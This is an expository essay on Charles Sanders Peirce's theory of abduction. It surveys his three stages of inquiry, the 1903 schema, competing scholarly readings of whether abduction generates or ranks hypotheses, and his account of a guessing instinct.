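# Peirce's abduction: a way of generating hypotheses or a way of ranking them?

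## What Peirce meant by abduction, and what is disputed

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) used "abduction" to mean the first stage of inquiry, in which someone meets a surprising fact and arrives at a hypothesis that would explain it. He worked on this kind of reasoning throughout a career of more than fifty years and changed his mind about it significantly. He called it "hypothesis" early on, and later "abduction" and "retroduction." Reichertz traces the word "abduction" to Julius Pacius, who used it in 1597 to translate Aristotle's *apagoge*.

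Readers of Peirce mostly agree about where abduction comes in an inquiry, but they disagree about what it involves. To "arrive at" a hypothesis can mean to think of it, or to choose it from several that somebody has already thought of, either because it looks worth testing or because it looks true. Peirce wrote sentences that support more than one of these readings. Many of them are in his *Collected Papers*, cited as CP (CP 5.189 is volume 5, paragraph 189).

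### Three stages of inquiry

Peirce set out his mature scheme in a 1901 paper on how to draw history from ancient documents. An inquiry begins with unexpected facts. Abduction supplies a hypothesis that would have led one to expect them. The inquirer then uses deduction to work out what else would have to be true, or at least very probable, if the hypothesis held. In the last stage, induction, the inquirer tests these predictions by experiment and, if one after another comes out right, begins to give the hypothesis "a standing among scientific results."

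Peirce's use of "induction" for testing a hypothesis is unusual, since the word normally means generalizing from cases. Bellucci, in *Eco and Peirce on Abduction*, explains why Peirce kept the word. Nobody can test everything that follows from a hypothesis, so the tester checks a sample of its predictions and generalizes, concluding that the rest would hold too. If a hypothesis has no testable predictions, there is nothing to sample. This is why Peirce required in *Pragmatism*, part of his 1903 Harvard lectures, that an admissible hypothesis be open to experimental test as well as explain the facts.

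Peirce illustrated the first stage with an anecdote. He had landed at a seaport in a Turkish province and was walking to a house he meant to visit when he met a man on horseback, surrounded by four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. Peirce could think of no one but the governor of the province who would be given so great an honor, so he inferred that this was the governor. His story ends there, but Francesco Bellucci and Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, two scholars of his logic, continued it through the other two stages. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans*, a book chapter comparing conceptions of abduction, reports their version.

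In the first stage, the surprising fact is the rider under his canopy. If he were the governor, the canopy and the horsemen would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that he is the governor. This wording follows a three-line schema that Peirce gave in 1903. For the second stage, Bellucci and Pietarinen add the background knowledge that governors of the province speak French and wear long shirts under their coats. If the man is the governor, he therefore speaks French and is wearing a long shirt. In the third stage, someone has to speak to him in French and find a way to look under his coat. If he answers in French and is wearing the shirt, the test has confirmed the hypothesis, at least provisionally. The test is weak, since many other dignitaries might speak French. Peirce preferred to test the most unlikely predictions.

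It is not obvious why the third stage should count as a different kind of reasoning from the first, since the French also fits the wording of the first stage: this man speaks French; if he were the governor, that would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that he is the governor. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* argues this way and concludes that scientists sometimes use abduction to confirm a hypothesis as well as to introduce one. The chapter presents this as its own view, not Peirce's. Peirce could have replied with a point from his 1901 piece on Hume and miracles, which Bellucci quotes. He wrote there that a fact does not support a hypothesis just by being among its consequences. It gives support when someone has successfully predicted it and the prediction was a haphazard specimen of all those the hypothesis yields. The canopy cannot give that kind of support, because it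 was what made Peirce think of the governor and so was bound to fit, whereas the man might well not have spoken French.

### The early theory and the "capital error"

In *Peirce's Abduction*, Bellucci and Pietarinen (2022) distinguish a first phase of Peirce's thinking, which uses largely the framework of the syllogism, from the mature phase, in which abduction is one of three steps. In the first phase, abduction was a form of argument that Peirce obtained by rearranging a valid deduction.

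In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, an 1878 magazine article, Peirce analyzed arguments like this one into a rule, a case and a result: goats are horned, bearded, cloven-hoofed ruminants (the rule); this animal is a goat (the case); therefore, this animal is a horned, bearded, cloven-hoofed ruminant (the result). Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Hypothesis, as Peirce then called abduction, goes from the rule and the result back to the case. In this example, that means inferring that the animal is a goat because goats have these features and it has them too.

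The goat example comes from *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction* (Bellucci and Pietarinen, 2020), which also gives one from Peirce's Harvard lectures of 1865: light gives certain phenomena, ether waves give the same phenomena, so light is ether waves. Both examples show how weak the inference is, since a Siberian ibex also has horns, a beard and cloven hooves, and physicists later gave up the ether.

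Arguments of this form end in a flat assertion. In the Turkish anecdote, which also dates from the early period, Peirce wrote, "I inferred that this was he." Bellucci and Pietarinen introduced the milder conclusion, that there is reason to suspect it, when they fitted the story to the wording of 1903.

By the turn of the century Peirce thought that he had put this argument in the wrong class. In the *Minute Logic*, a book he was drafting in 1902, he wrote that his 1883 essay on probable inference contained a "capital error" (CP 2.102). He had failed to see that the reasoning he was describing "could not be the reasoning by which we are led to adopt a hypothesis." According to Bellucci, it was induction. The observer finds that an animal has a few of the characters of a goat and concludes that it has all the others, much as somebody judges a sack of beans by a handful. The handful is a sample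 of things, while the horns and beard are a sample of characters. Peirce came to class this as qualitative induction, so abduction proper had to be something else.

Peirce repeated this admission more than once. In *MS 475-476 (1903)*, the manuscript of one of his Lowell Lectures, he says he was so preoccupied with induction in 1883 that he "forgot the peculiarities of Abduction." In a letter of 1910, at CP 8.227, he admitted that he had more or less mixed up the two in almost everything he printed before 1900. His view seems to have changed in the 1890s. He already describes the 1883 treatment as a mistake in an 1898 lecture, and Bellucci places the fundamental change in the decade before the *Minute Logic*. The date of a passage therefore matters when quoting Peirce on abduction.

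Another of his examples, from a 1902 grant application, shows the change clearly because it is so similar to the goat example. Peirce imagines sitting in a streetcar opposite a man whose looks and behavior combine traits he is surprised to find in one person. An ex-priest would have all of them. On the early theory, the argument could stop there, with the conclusion that the man is an ex-priest. In the 1902 example, it continues with a test. An ex-priest should have a tonsure, a shaved patch on the crown of the head, so Peirce says something calculated to make the man take off his hat, and finds the tonsure.

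### Forming a hypothesis or choosing one

Peirce gave abduction a place in the sequence, but that did not settle what it consists of. His word in the "capital error" passage is "adopt." Bellucci reads the passage as saying that abduction proper is the *forming* of an explanatory hypothesis, but adopting a hypothesis, like adopting a child, seems to require that it already exist. The 1901 paper is ambiguous in the same way. Peirce there defines abduction as the step of "adopting a hypothesis as being suggested by the facts," and it is hard to tell whether the emphasis is on the suggesting or the adopting.

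In other passages Peirce favored one reading. At CP 5.171, from the Harvard lectures of 1903, he called abduction "the process of forming an explanatory hypothesis" and added that no other logical operation introduces a new idea. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* cites the paragraph as 5.172 and quotes the plural "hypotheses." The correct number is 5.171, as given by Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, and by Queiroz and Merrell.) At CP 7.219, however, in the 1901 paper, Peirce discussed the principles that should guide abduction and explained the word as the process of choosing a hypothesis. In another text of 1901, at CP 6.525, he included in abduction a preference for one hypothesis over others that would explain the facts equally well.

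Peirce wrote the two descriptions only two years apart, both after his change of mind, so they don't divide into an early theory and a late one. They also appear together in the same texts. In CP 7.219, the paragraph about choosing, Peirce also remarks that abduction is "nothing but guessing," which is an odd thing to say of a choice made on principle. In the Lowell manuscript, he recalls that his 1883 essay had left untouched the processes of thought by which "scientific conceptions are evolved," which sounds like a complaint that the essay missed how ideas originate. Later in the same manuscript, he names economy of money, time, thought and energy as the leading consideration in abduction. Economy matters to someone who has too many hypotheses, and Peirce says there that proposals for them come in an overwhelming flood.

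### Four readings

Mohammadian starts from three interpretations of Peirce that Daniel McKaughan distinguished in 2008, and adds a fourth. The Turkish rider can illustrate all four if we give Peirce more hypotheses to rank. He could think of only one, so suppose he had also considered that the man might be a visiting prince or a bridegroom on the way to his wedding.

On the **generative reading**, abduction is forming explanatory hypotheses. Peirce was doing it when he thought of the governor, the prince and the bridegroom, and anything he did with the list afterwards was not abduction. N. R. Hanson read Kepler's discovery of elliptical orbits as abduction in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise assigns Peirce's abduction to the "context of discovery," the part of science in which people come up with theories rather than assess them.

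On the **evaluative reading**, abduction is a way of judging hypotheses we already have. This reading has two versions. On McKaughan's **pursuit reading**, we use abduction to choose which hypothesis to test first. On the **justificatory reading**, abduction gives us grounds for believing a hypothesis true or probable. These two judgments can favor different hypotheses. Peirce might think the governor by far the most likely of the three but test the bridegroom first, because any passer-by could tell him whether there was a wedding that day. In the Lowell manuscript, he wrote that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, the quick one should go first "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less." So an argument that abduction evaluates hypotheses does not show that it bears on whether they are true.

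Some of Peirce's text supports the justificatory reading. In the 1901 paper he asks for a hypothesis that is "likely in itself," and his 1903 schema concludes that there is reason to suspect that something is true. Most of the evidence from his mature work counts against it. In the Lowell manuscript he wrote that abduction "commits us to nothing" and merely puts a hypothesis on the "docket of cases to be tried." He let likelihood count in extreme cases, but only as one factor in reckoning cost. In a 1905 draft letter to Victoria Welby, an English philosopher of language, he proposed rewording the conclusion of an abduction as "It is to be inquired whether A is not true." Bellucci and Pietarinen take this to be a distinct kind of statement, weaker than an assertion but stronger than an idle question, since it recommends going to some expense to find out. McKaughan and Mohammadian, who disagree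 about much else, both reject the justificatory reading.

As an account of Peirce, then, it is the weakest of the four, though it is close to what philosophers now usually mean by abduction. Many equate abduction with Gilbert Harman's inference to the best explanation (IBE), in which one infers that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than any rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Peirce's writings on abduction contain no reference to a best explanation.

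On the **two-stage reading**, abduction includes both generating hypotheses and ranking them for testing. When Peirce's three candidates occur to him and he decides which to look into first, both steps are part of abduction. Mohammadian defends a version called the "Unified Interpretation," in which instinct produces a few plausible hypotheses and rules then put them in order. Queiroz and Merrell also divide abduction into forming hypotheses and selecting among them, citing CP 6.525. Kapitan's entry in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000) likewise describes generating explanatory hypotheses and selecting some for further scrutiny, although Mohammadian counts Kapitan among the defenders of the pursuit reading. The two-stage reading fits more of Peirce's sentences than the others do, but it has to explain why having an idea and deciding when to test it should count as a single inference.

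## The three-line schema of 1903 and where the hypothesis enters

Arguments about these readings keep returning to one short passage, CP 5.189, from the last of the lectures Peirce gave at Harvard in 1903. Abduction, he told his audience, is "very little hampered by logical rules," but it is still an inference and has "a perfectly definite logical form." The form has two premises and a conclusion:

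- First premise: "The surprising fact, C, is observed."
- Second premise: "But if A were true, C would be a matter of course."
- Conclusion: "Hence, there is reason to suspect that A is true."

C is the fact and A is the hypothesis. It is hard to find a step in these lines that forms or ranks hypotheses, though one would expect such a step if abduction does either.

### What each line supplies

In the first premise, something happens that the inquirer did not expect, and this prompts the inference. *Peirce and the Neo-Peirceans* doubts that surprise is necessary. The psychologist Edward Tolman knew of an experiment in which rats had shown latent learning (learning that stays hidden until there is a reason to use it) in a maze of six units, so he was probably not surprised when rats showed it again in a maze of fourteen. He still inferred that rats navigate with a mental map, because a map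 would explain how they performed. The paper counts this inference as abduction. Peirce would probably have called the second maze a test, and therefore induction.

The second premise introduces the hypothesis, A, and connects it to the surprising fact, C. Because the premise is a conditional, the inquirer can accept it without believing A. She only has to see that C, which was odd given what she believed before, would not be odd if A were true.

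Peirce was inconsistent about how tight this connection must be. In the 1901 piece on Hume, which Bellucci and Pietarinen quote, he says that a supposed state of things explains a phenomenon if the phenomenon would be a *necessary* consequence of it. In his paper on ancient documents, from the same year, the hypothesis need only make the facts very probable. Burks (1946), in *Peirce's Theory of Abduction*, takes the strict view that a hypothesis explains the facts if one can deduce them from it. The looser view fits the example of the Turkish rider better, since a governor might sometimes go out without his canopy.

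The conclusion has to be weak, because if the third line were "A is true," the argument would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It would be like concluding that it has rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet, when somebody may have washed the street. Peirce avoids the fallacy by claiming less. In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, the part of the lecture that contains the schema, he distinguishes an argument's validity from its strength. He says a weak argument is perfectly logical as long as it is not presented as stronger than it is.

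Peirce also says there that the conclusion of an abduction "is not necessarily at the weakest grade of surmise." So one abduction can justify a stronger suspicion than another. But the schema does not show how strong the suspicion should be, because its third line is the same for an excellent guess and a desperate one.

### The hypothesis is already in the second premise

In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised what has become the standard objection to the generative reading. If abduction forms a hypothesis, the inference should produce A. But A already appears in the second premise, and anyone who can state that premise has thought of A. Frankfurt therefore concluded, in words that Mohammadian quotes, that A "must have been invented before the conclusion was drawn."

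Peirce had made nearly the same observation himself. In the sentence after the schema, he says that nobody can abductively conjecture A until "its entire content is already present" in the second premise. The remark fits his purpose in this part of the lecture, where he was considering the thesis that all our conceptions come, in substance, from perception. An opponent might suspect that abduction brings in conceptions from somewhere else. Peirce offered the schema, now the best-known formula for abduction, to show how it might not, and so to defend the claim that "quite new conceptions cannot be obtained from abduction."

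That is awkward for the generative reading. Its defenders' favorite text, the remark at CP 5.171 that only abduction introduces new ideas, comes from the same lectures.

The two passages can perhaps be reconciled if a new idea can be a new combination of old parts. Peirce considered the objection that, on his account, even the most fantastic hypothesis must once have appeared whole in perception. He answered that reasoning can join separate perceptions and rearrange their parts. In reply to a further objection, he added that the material of a conclusion need only be in the premises "piecemeal." When Peirce met the rider, he already had the idea of a governor and could see a man under a canopy, but connecting the two could still have been new.

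This supports the generative reading less than it seems to. Peirce credits *deduction* with joining perceptions. It first gathers them into a whole and can then connect parts of that whole more closely. He says that a wholly new element in a conclusion was never inferred, and that its first appearance counts as a perceptual judgment. The material of thought must ultimately come from "the uncontrolled part of the mind," because a series of controlled acts has to start somewhere. Peirce called the source of good guesses insight, but the schema does not include it.

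In 1986 Douglas Anderson replied to Frankfurt that the A in the second premise and the A in the conclusion are the same hypothesis, and that both can occur to someone at the same moment. The premise comes first only in the logical sense that the conclusion depends on it. This seems true to experience. Peirce could have thought of a governor, realized that a governor would have a canopy, and begun to suspect something all at once.

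So Frankfurt's "before" is too strong. But Mohammadian points out that Anderson has shown only that A *can* be new when the inference takes place. The reasoner may already have it. If Peirce's host had written to him that morning to say that the governor was in town, Peirce would have had the hypothesis before he saw the rider, and his reasoning would have fitted the schema equally well. If abduction generates ideas and the schema is its form, this should be impossible. Also, even if premise and conclusion come in a single flash, that doesn't show that either produced the other, and the flash still needs an explanation.

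Michael Hoffmann objected in 1999 that the schema does not explain how A arises, no matter when A enters. The schema relates a hypothesis to a surprising fact and to a modest verdict on the hypothesis. Mohammadian illustrates this with Newton. Universal gravitation would explain why the apple fell, so there is reason to suspect that it is true, but someone could know all this and have no idea how Newton came to think of gravitation.

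Hoffmann's objection is stronger than Frankfurt's because Anderson's reply does not answer it. The objection also applies to Peirce's earlier theory, since in the argument about the goat, the word "goat" occurs in the rule before it occurs in the conclusion. Peirce changed a great deal about abduction when he gave up the syllogism as his model, but the hypothesis still appeared in a premise before it appeared in the conclusion.

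A defender of the generative reading could answer that we should not expect any formula to do more. Burks's argument supports this answer. If known principles largely governed abduction, he says, it would apply knowledge we already have and involve no discovery. That may well be right, but it is a reason to think that generating hypotheses has no logical form, and it leaves unclear what Peirce's "perfectly definite logical form" is the form of.

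### Why the schema does not rank hypotheses either

The schema could instead be the form of an evaluation. On the pursuit reading, the inquirer already has hypotheses, so A's presence in the second premise is not a problem. But the schema is a very poor way of choosing among hypotheses.

Peirce could run the schema on each of his three candidates, the governor, the visiting prince and the bridegroom, because each would make the canopy a matter of course. Each time, he would conclude that there is reason to suspect that the man is that candidate. He still wouldn't know which to investigate first, because the schema doesn't compare A with rival hypotheses or include the cost of testing it. The economy of research, Peirce's principle for ordering tests, depends on that cost.

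Absurd hypotheses also fit the schema, as Peter Achinstein complained in 1970 and Thomas Nickles in 1980. Mohammadian, citing both, gives the example of a philosopher writing a paper. If someone were going to pay him a million dollars for it, his writing it would be a matter of course, but it hardly follows that this explanation is worth investigating.

According to Igor Douven's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt had already seen the general problem. After finding that the schema cannot produce hypotheses, he considered whether it could select the ones worth testing. He decided that it could not, because Peirce himself accepted that indefinitely many hypotheses might account for any given fact, and the schema would select all of them.

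Mohammadian, by contrast, lists Frankfurt among those who hold the pursuit reading. Douven is more likely to be right, because he sets out the steps by which Frankfurt arrived at the proposal and then rejected it, whereas Mohammadian only names him. Paavola (2004), in *Abduction Through Grammar, Critic, and Methodeutic*, also places Frankfurt among the critics who deny that abduction is a viable kind of inference, especially as a logic of discovery. Still, the two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The argument that Douven reports is against one particular test for selecting hypotheses, which is whether they would make the fact a matter of course. Someone could reject that test and still think that Peirce meant abduction to select hypotheses by a better one.

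Douven doubts that Frankfurt's argument works. Frankfurt seems to assume that a hypothesis accounts for a fact if it entails it, but hardly any philosopher of science now thinks that entailment is enough for explanation. "A matter of course" could reasonably mean that the hypothesis gives a *satisfactory* explanation. Infinitely many hypotheses might entail the fact, and only a handful explain it satisfactorily. Douven leaves it to Peirce scholars to decide whether Peirce can have meant the phrase this way.

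Douven's reading gets little support from Peirce's 1901 definition in the piece on Hume, where Peirce writes of necessary consequences. That is close to the entailment view Douven wants to avoid. Even if Douven is right about the phrase, his reading doesn't rule out the million-dollar hypothesis. Being paid a million dollars would fully explain why somebody would write a paper, but it is very improbable, because nobody pays philosophers that much. A stricter standard of explanation won't exclude a hypothesis that explains well but is improbable.

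In his paper on ancient documents, Peirce required a hypothesis to be "likely in itself" as well as to make the facts likely. The first requirement would exclude an implausible hypothesis even if it made the facts likely. The schema of 1903 includes only the second.

Peirce may have left the rest out because he never meant the schema to be a complete test. He introduced it by saying that an inquirer cannot admit a hypothesis *unless* she supposes that it would account for at least some of the facts, which is a necessary condition. A little later in the same lecture, in *Pragmatism*, he says that of course a hypothesis must explain the facts, and then asks, "But what other conditions ought it to fulfill to be good?" On this view the million-dollar hypothesis does not count against the schema, because it has met only the first of several conditions. But the word "hence" in the third line presents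 the suspicion as following from the two premises alone.

### Adding the missing premises

In a series of articles in the 1990s, Tomis Kapitan made the most determined attempt to complete the schema. Shaffer (2022), in *Integrating Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, sets out Kapitan's versions one by one. Kapitan wanted a form of argument that would respect several of Peirce's commitments at once. The two that cause most of the trouble are Peirce's claims that abduction both generates hypotheses and selects some for further examination, and that it is a kind of reasoning distinct from deduction and induction.

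Every version keeps Peirce's two premises and adds a third, that the hypothesis is more economical than the competitors the inquirer has in mind, but the versions have different conclusions.

The first keeps Peirce's conclusion, that there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true, but the new premise does not support that conclusion. The bridegroom hypothesis is easy to check, which is a reason to check it early but not a reason to think there was a wedding.

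In the second version, the conclusion is that the hypothesis is more *plausible* than its competitors. Kapitan could not take "plausible" to mean "worthy of belief," because Peirce denied that abduction makes a hypothesis probable. The word has to mean something closer to "explanatory and economical." But the premises already state that the hypothesis is both, so the conclusion follows deductively, and the argument cannot be a third kind of reasoning distinct from deduction and induction.

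The third version then accepts the hypothesis on probation. Kapitan thought this confused abduction with inference to the best explanation and left out abduction's role in discovery. He also argued that accepting a hypothesis on probation is no different from accepting it as plausible, which would make the third version the same as the second.

The last version concludes that anyone who wants an explanation of the surprising fact should examine this hypothesis further. Kapitan thought this version the most revealing because it treats abduction as practical reasoning, which ends by recommending an action. Its conclusion is also close to the one Peirce proposed to Lady Welby in 1905, which recommends an inquiry into the hypothesis. But Kapitan did not think this version gave Peirce a third kind of reasoning either. In his entry for The Commens Encyclopedia, he concludes that selecting a hypothesis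 is a practical inference that is deductively valid when it is correct, and that generating one is not an inference.

Kapitan's results count against Peirce's classification of arguments, but they don't affect the practice of ranking hypotheses. The classification mattered a great deal to Peirce, and Bellucci and Pietarinen show that as early as 1865 he was arguing that none of the three kinds of inference can be reduced to another. But the results seem harmless for someone who only wants to know which hypothesis to test first. A rule for ordering tests is no worse if its recommendations follow deductively from the facts about cost and explanatory power, and if anything it is easier to check.

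The added premise cannot support the generative reading. To judge one hypothesis more economical than its competitors, the inquirer must already have the competitors. Kapitan's versions therefore need several hypotheses at the start, whereas the original schema needed one.

Dov Gabbay and John Woods proposed a different schema in *The Reach of Abduction* (2005). It starts from a question that the reasoner cannot answer from what she knows or could readily find out. Some proposition H, which she does not know to be true, would give her an answer if she could add it to what she knows. If H also meets certain further conditions, which the schema leaves blank, she may conjecture H and use it provisionally.

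Gabbay and Woods drop Peirce's requirement of surprise, so any unanswered question can prompt an abduction, and Tolman's second maze would no longer be a problem. They are also more explicit than Peirce about how little the reasoner gains. In *Ignorance and Semantic Tableaux*, Woods (2007) describes abductive inference in their model as "ignorance-preserving" and calls this a principal difference from a rival model by the logician Atocha Aliseda. Someone who conjectures that the rider is the governor still does not know who he is, and has only a hypothesis to work from. Peirce's "reason to suspect" has much the same effect, but a reader can more easily mistake it for a small amount of evidence.

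Their schema does no better than Peirce's on the two main complaints. H already appears before the conclusion, and nothing explains where it came from. The blank line for further conditions at least provides an explicit place for plausibility or cost, but somebody still has to fill it in, and all the ranking would happen in that step.

### How much the schema mattered to Peirce

Mohammadian thinks commentators should base their interpretation of abduction on insight and economy rather than on the schema, which he calls "at best marginal" to Peirce's mature theory. If the schema describes neither the generating nor the ranking of hypotheses, he argues, that counts against the schema. He says "the logical form must go" when it conflicts with a reading of abduction.

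Mohammadian argues partly from emphasis. Peirce returned repeatedly to insight and economy, but according to Mohammadian he gave abduction a logical form only once in his later work, in the 1903 lecture, and never mentioned that form again. Mohammadian also cites two texts in which Peirce seems to turn against formalism. In the "capital error" passage of 1902, Peirce blamed his mistake in part on having made syllogistic forms "more fundamental than they really are." In a 1910 letter to the editor Paul Carus (CP 8.228), he wrote that logicians had failed to recognize abduction as an inference because they had "so narrow and formalistic a conception of inference." Mohammadian doubts that Peirce would have blamed other logicians for being formalistic if he still believed that he had found the form of abduction.

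Mohammadian's side has some further support, since Peirce did not sound very attached to the schema even when he presented it. He followed it with the words "Whether this be a correct account of the matter or not," and said that the mere possibility of such an account was enough for his argument. In the Lowell lecture of the same year, *MS 475-476 (1903)*, he told his audience that he had stopped introducing abduction through the syllogism because doing so conveys little of abduction's real nature except to someone who has thought very deeply about syllogisms.

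But most of this evidence concerns the syllogism, and the 1903 schema is not one of Peirce's old syllogistic figures. Peirce wrote the "capital error" passage a year before the schema, so he cannot have been retracting the schema in it.

The letter to Carus is better evidence, though it depends on a parenthesis in which Peirce defines a formalistic conception of inference as one that takes an inference "as necessarily having formulated judgments for its premises." He is complaining that logicians expected every premise to be a judgment already put into words. An inquirer can be struck by a strange sight, and begin to suspect an explanation, before she has put anything into words. This is a reason not to treat the three lines as a transcript of her thoughts, but it does not show that abduction has no form that a logician could write down afterwards. Ten paragraphs later in the *Collected Papers*,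 at CP 8.238, Peirce still tells Carus that abduction "from actual fact" infers only "what may be," which is a fair summary of the first and third lines.

The claim that Peirce never returned to the form is also too strong. Two years after the lecture, in the draft letter to Lady Welby, he was still revising the third line, with the letter A in it. In the same draft he suggested calling the whole thing "Reasoning from Surprise to Inquiry," a name that covers both ends of the schema. He never sent the letter, and he did not write out all three lines again in it, so Mohammadian could fairly say that this is not much evidence. But it suggests that Peirce had not lost interest in the form. Bellucci and Pietarinen go to the other extreme and say, in passing and without argument, that the problem of logical form was "central to Peirce."

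Mohammadian's narrower point, that the schema doesn't settle whether the generative or the pursuit reading is right, is more convincing. The schema describes a step between thinking of a hypothesis and deciding when to test it. Someone who has already thought of a hypothesis, by whatever means, notices that it would explain what puzzled her. Without that step she would have no reason to put the hypothesis on her list, but afterward she still doesn't know whether to test it first or last.

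## Abduction as generation: Peirce's guessing instinct

Anyone who uses the 1903 schema must already have a hypothesis, so a reader who thinks that abduction produces hypotheses has to look elsewhere in Peirce for an explanation of how. Peirce's explanation was that people have an instinct for guessing, which he often called insight and described as "the sheet-anchor of science" (CP 7.220). The generative reading depends heavily on whether this instinct exists and whether using it counts as reasoning.

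### Reasons for the generative reading

The main support for this reading is Peirce's own wording. In 1902 he called abduction "originary" (CP 2.96), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that it covers "all the operations by which theories and conceptions are engendered" (CP 5.590). In the manuscript of another Lowell Lecture, *MS 473 474 1903 Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he says that when a surprise upsets our habits of thinking, we feel the need of a new idea that would connect the surprise with our earlier experience. Abduction is the reasoning "by which we come to set up a hypothesis." Someone who needs a new idea does not yet have a list of hypotheses to rank. Paavola finds that Peirce's latest formulations lean further toward generation, although in 1908 he still counted a "final estimation" of the hypothesis's plausibility as part of the first stage.

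N. R. Hanson, who revived Peirce's abduction in the 1950s, wanted to show that philosophers could study discovery at all. Most of his contemporaries thought that philosophy could analyze how scientists justify theories but had to leave the origin of theories to psychology. According to Paavola's *On the Origin of Ideas* (2006), Hanson held that scientists' reasons for *suggesting* a hypothesis are logical as well as psychological. He later added that a scientist can have good reason to expect a certain kind of hypothesis before she has any particular one. In the Turkish example, the canopy gives Peirce reason to expect an explanation involving rank or ceremony before he thinks of the governor. That narrows the search, but he still has to think of the governor. Critics such as Thomas Nickles concluded that Hanson had at most a logic for assessing hypotheses in a preliminary way.

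Jaakko Hintikka had a more general reason. He thought the basic problem of contemporary epistemology was to understand ampliative reasoning, in which the conclusion goes beyond the premises, and that Peirce had raised this problem with abduction. In Peirce's mature scheme, only abduction can supply the new content.

Gerhard Minnameier and Daniel Campos both distinguish abduction from inference to the best explanation. Minnameier argues that judging which explanation is best belongs to what Peirce called induction, so abduction must be something else. Campos, whom Mohammadian quotes, describes abduction as "an in-depth account of the process of generating explanatory hypotheses." He objects that inference to the best explanation mixes generating hypotheses with evaluating them, which he considers two forms of inference with different aims. These arguments are strong against the justificatory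 reading but much weaker against the pursuit reading, in which abduction does not judge what is true.

Yu and Zenker (2017) make the strictest claim. In *Peirce Knew Why Abduction Isn't IBE*, they hold that only generating hypotheses is abductive in Peirce's sense. They point out that Peirce does not compare his hypothesis with any rival in the Turkish rider example, or in another about fossil fish found far inland. They also argue that one must conjecture a hypothesis before evaluating it, but can conjecture one without ever evaluating it.

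The examples are weak evidence because both come from Peirce's early period, when by his own later account he was mixing up abduction and induction. Yu and Zenker also go too far when they say he did not treat selection as an aspect of abduction. They quote CP 6.525 on another point but don't mention that Peirce there includes a preference among hypotheses in abduction.

Yu and Zenker's own account also needs some selection. Gasoline rain would explain a wet road in the morning, but they do not count it as a hypothesis in Peirce's sense, because he required hypotheses to be plausible as well as possible. They connect this exclusion with the economy of research, which sounds like deliberate ranking. Peirce's answer that the idea of gasoline rain normally never occurs to anyone suits their reading better.

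### How a dozen guesses can be enough

In the Harvard lectures (CP 5.172), Peirce imagined a physicist who comes across a new phenomenon in his laboratory. Peirce asked how the physicist knows that it has nothing to do with the conjunctions of the planets, or with some word of mystical power that the dowager empress of China happened to pronounce at the same time a year earlier. He reckoned that one could make "trillions of trillions" of hypotheses, of which only one is true, yet the physicist comes very close to it after two or three guesses, "or at the very most a dozen."

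Mohammadian distinguishes two functions that insight must perform. Its inventive function is to produce guesses, and its restrictive function is to produce only plausible ones, so the hypothesis about the empress never comes up. Insight can do both without being reliable. Peirce thought it was wrong more often than right, but not overwhelmingly so (CP 5.173), so its guesses still need testing.

A rough calculation, which is not Peirce's, shows how much work this leaves to the restrictive function. Suppose there are 10^24 possible hypotheses (a trillion trillions), all equally likely at the start. A yes-or-no answer that halves the field supplies one bit of information, and it takes about 80 halvings to get from 10^24 hypotheses down to one. The physicist does not have to get down to one before he starts testing, because he can afford twelve guesses. But going from twelve hypotheses to one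 takes fewer than four halvings:

log₂(10^24) − log₂(12) ≈ 79.7 − 3.6 ≈ 76 bits

So restriction has to supply about 76 of the 80 bits, which means excluding all but about one in 10^23 of the possibilities before the physicist tests anything.

Peirce used a smaller number in his 1907 essay *Guessing*. He supposed that a "fantastic being" might connect any phenomenon with a million others, and each of those with all the rest, which would give about a million million hypotheses. With that number, restriction has to supply only about 36 bits, which is still far too much to attribute to luck, as Peirce said.

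The calculation does not show that an *instinct* restricts the hypotheses we consider. A physicist ignores the empress's words because he knows enough about his instruments to rule out an effect from speech in China. Peirce accepted that knowledge can narrow the options in this way. In *Guessing*, he considers someone trying to work out what belief led a man to act as he did. If we know the man is prone to extravagant beliefs, we still have to guess, but from fewer hypotheses.

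He could reply that this only moves the problem to an earlier stage. He thought all of science had grown out of simple guesses, so someone had to make good guesses before there was any science to help. But early guesses did not need to be nearly as good if people had time to discard the bad ones and learn from them. Paavola reports that Nicholas Rescher proposed replacing the instinct with "methodological Darwinism," on which people guide their inquiries by methods that emerged through trial and error. On this view, the 76 bits could have accumulated over many generations.

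Peirce thought human history was too short for anyone to have reached our present theories by chance. This is a good argument against the view that people guess blindly at each new theory, but a much weaker one against Rescher, who does not hold that view.

Peirce's evidence for how few guesses scientists need is also selective. In *Guessing* he relies on "Galileo and other masters of science," who are famous because they guessed right. To estimate how well people guess in general, he would have to include the scientists who spent their careers on hypotheses nobody now remembers.

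### The stolen watch

In *Guessing*, Peirce illustrated the instinct with a story from many years earlier. After traveling by steamer from Boston to New York, he left a $350 watch belonging to the US Coast Survey in his stateroom, with his own chain and overcoat. When he went back, they were gone. He had all the boat's Black waiters, about twenty men, stand in a row and chatted a little with each, hoping the thief would give himself away. When he learned nothing, he walked off a few steps and told himself he had to name someone even if he had no reason. In less than a minute he was certain which man it was.

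The Pinkerton detective agency preferred to follow a different waiter, a known crook. But when the watch turned up at a pawnbroker's shop, the pawnbroker's description matched Peirce's suspect. Peirce went to the man's apartment, found the chain at the bottom of a trunk, and recovered his coat from the apartment across the landing.

He compared this with experiments he and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow had run at Johns Hopkins University. The subject felt a pressure on one finger, then a slightly larger or smaller pressure, then the original one again. The change was often less than one percent. The subject rated his confidence that he could tell the difference from zero to three, then had to say whether the middle pressure had been greater or less, even if his confidence was zero. Peirce recalled almost a thousand answers given at zero confidence, of which about three in five were right.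 Random guessing would have been extraordinarily unlikely to produce a result that good over so many trials.

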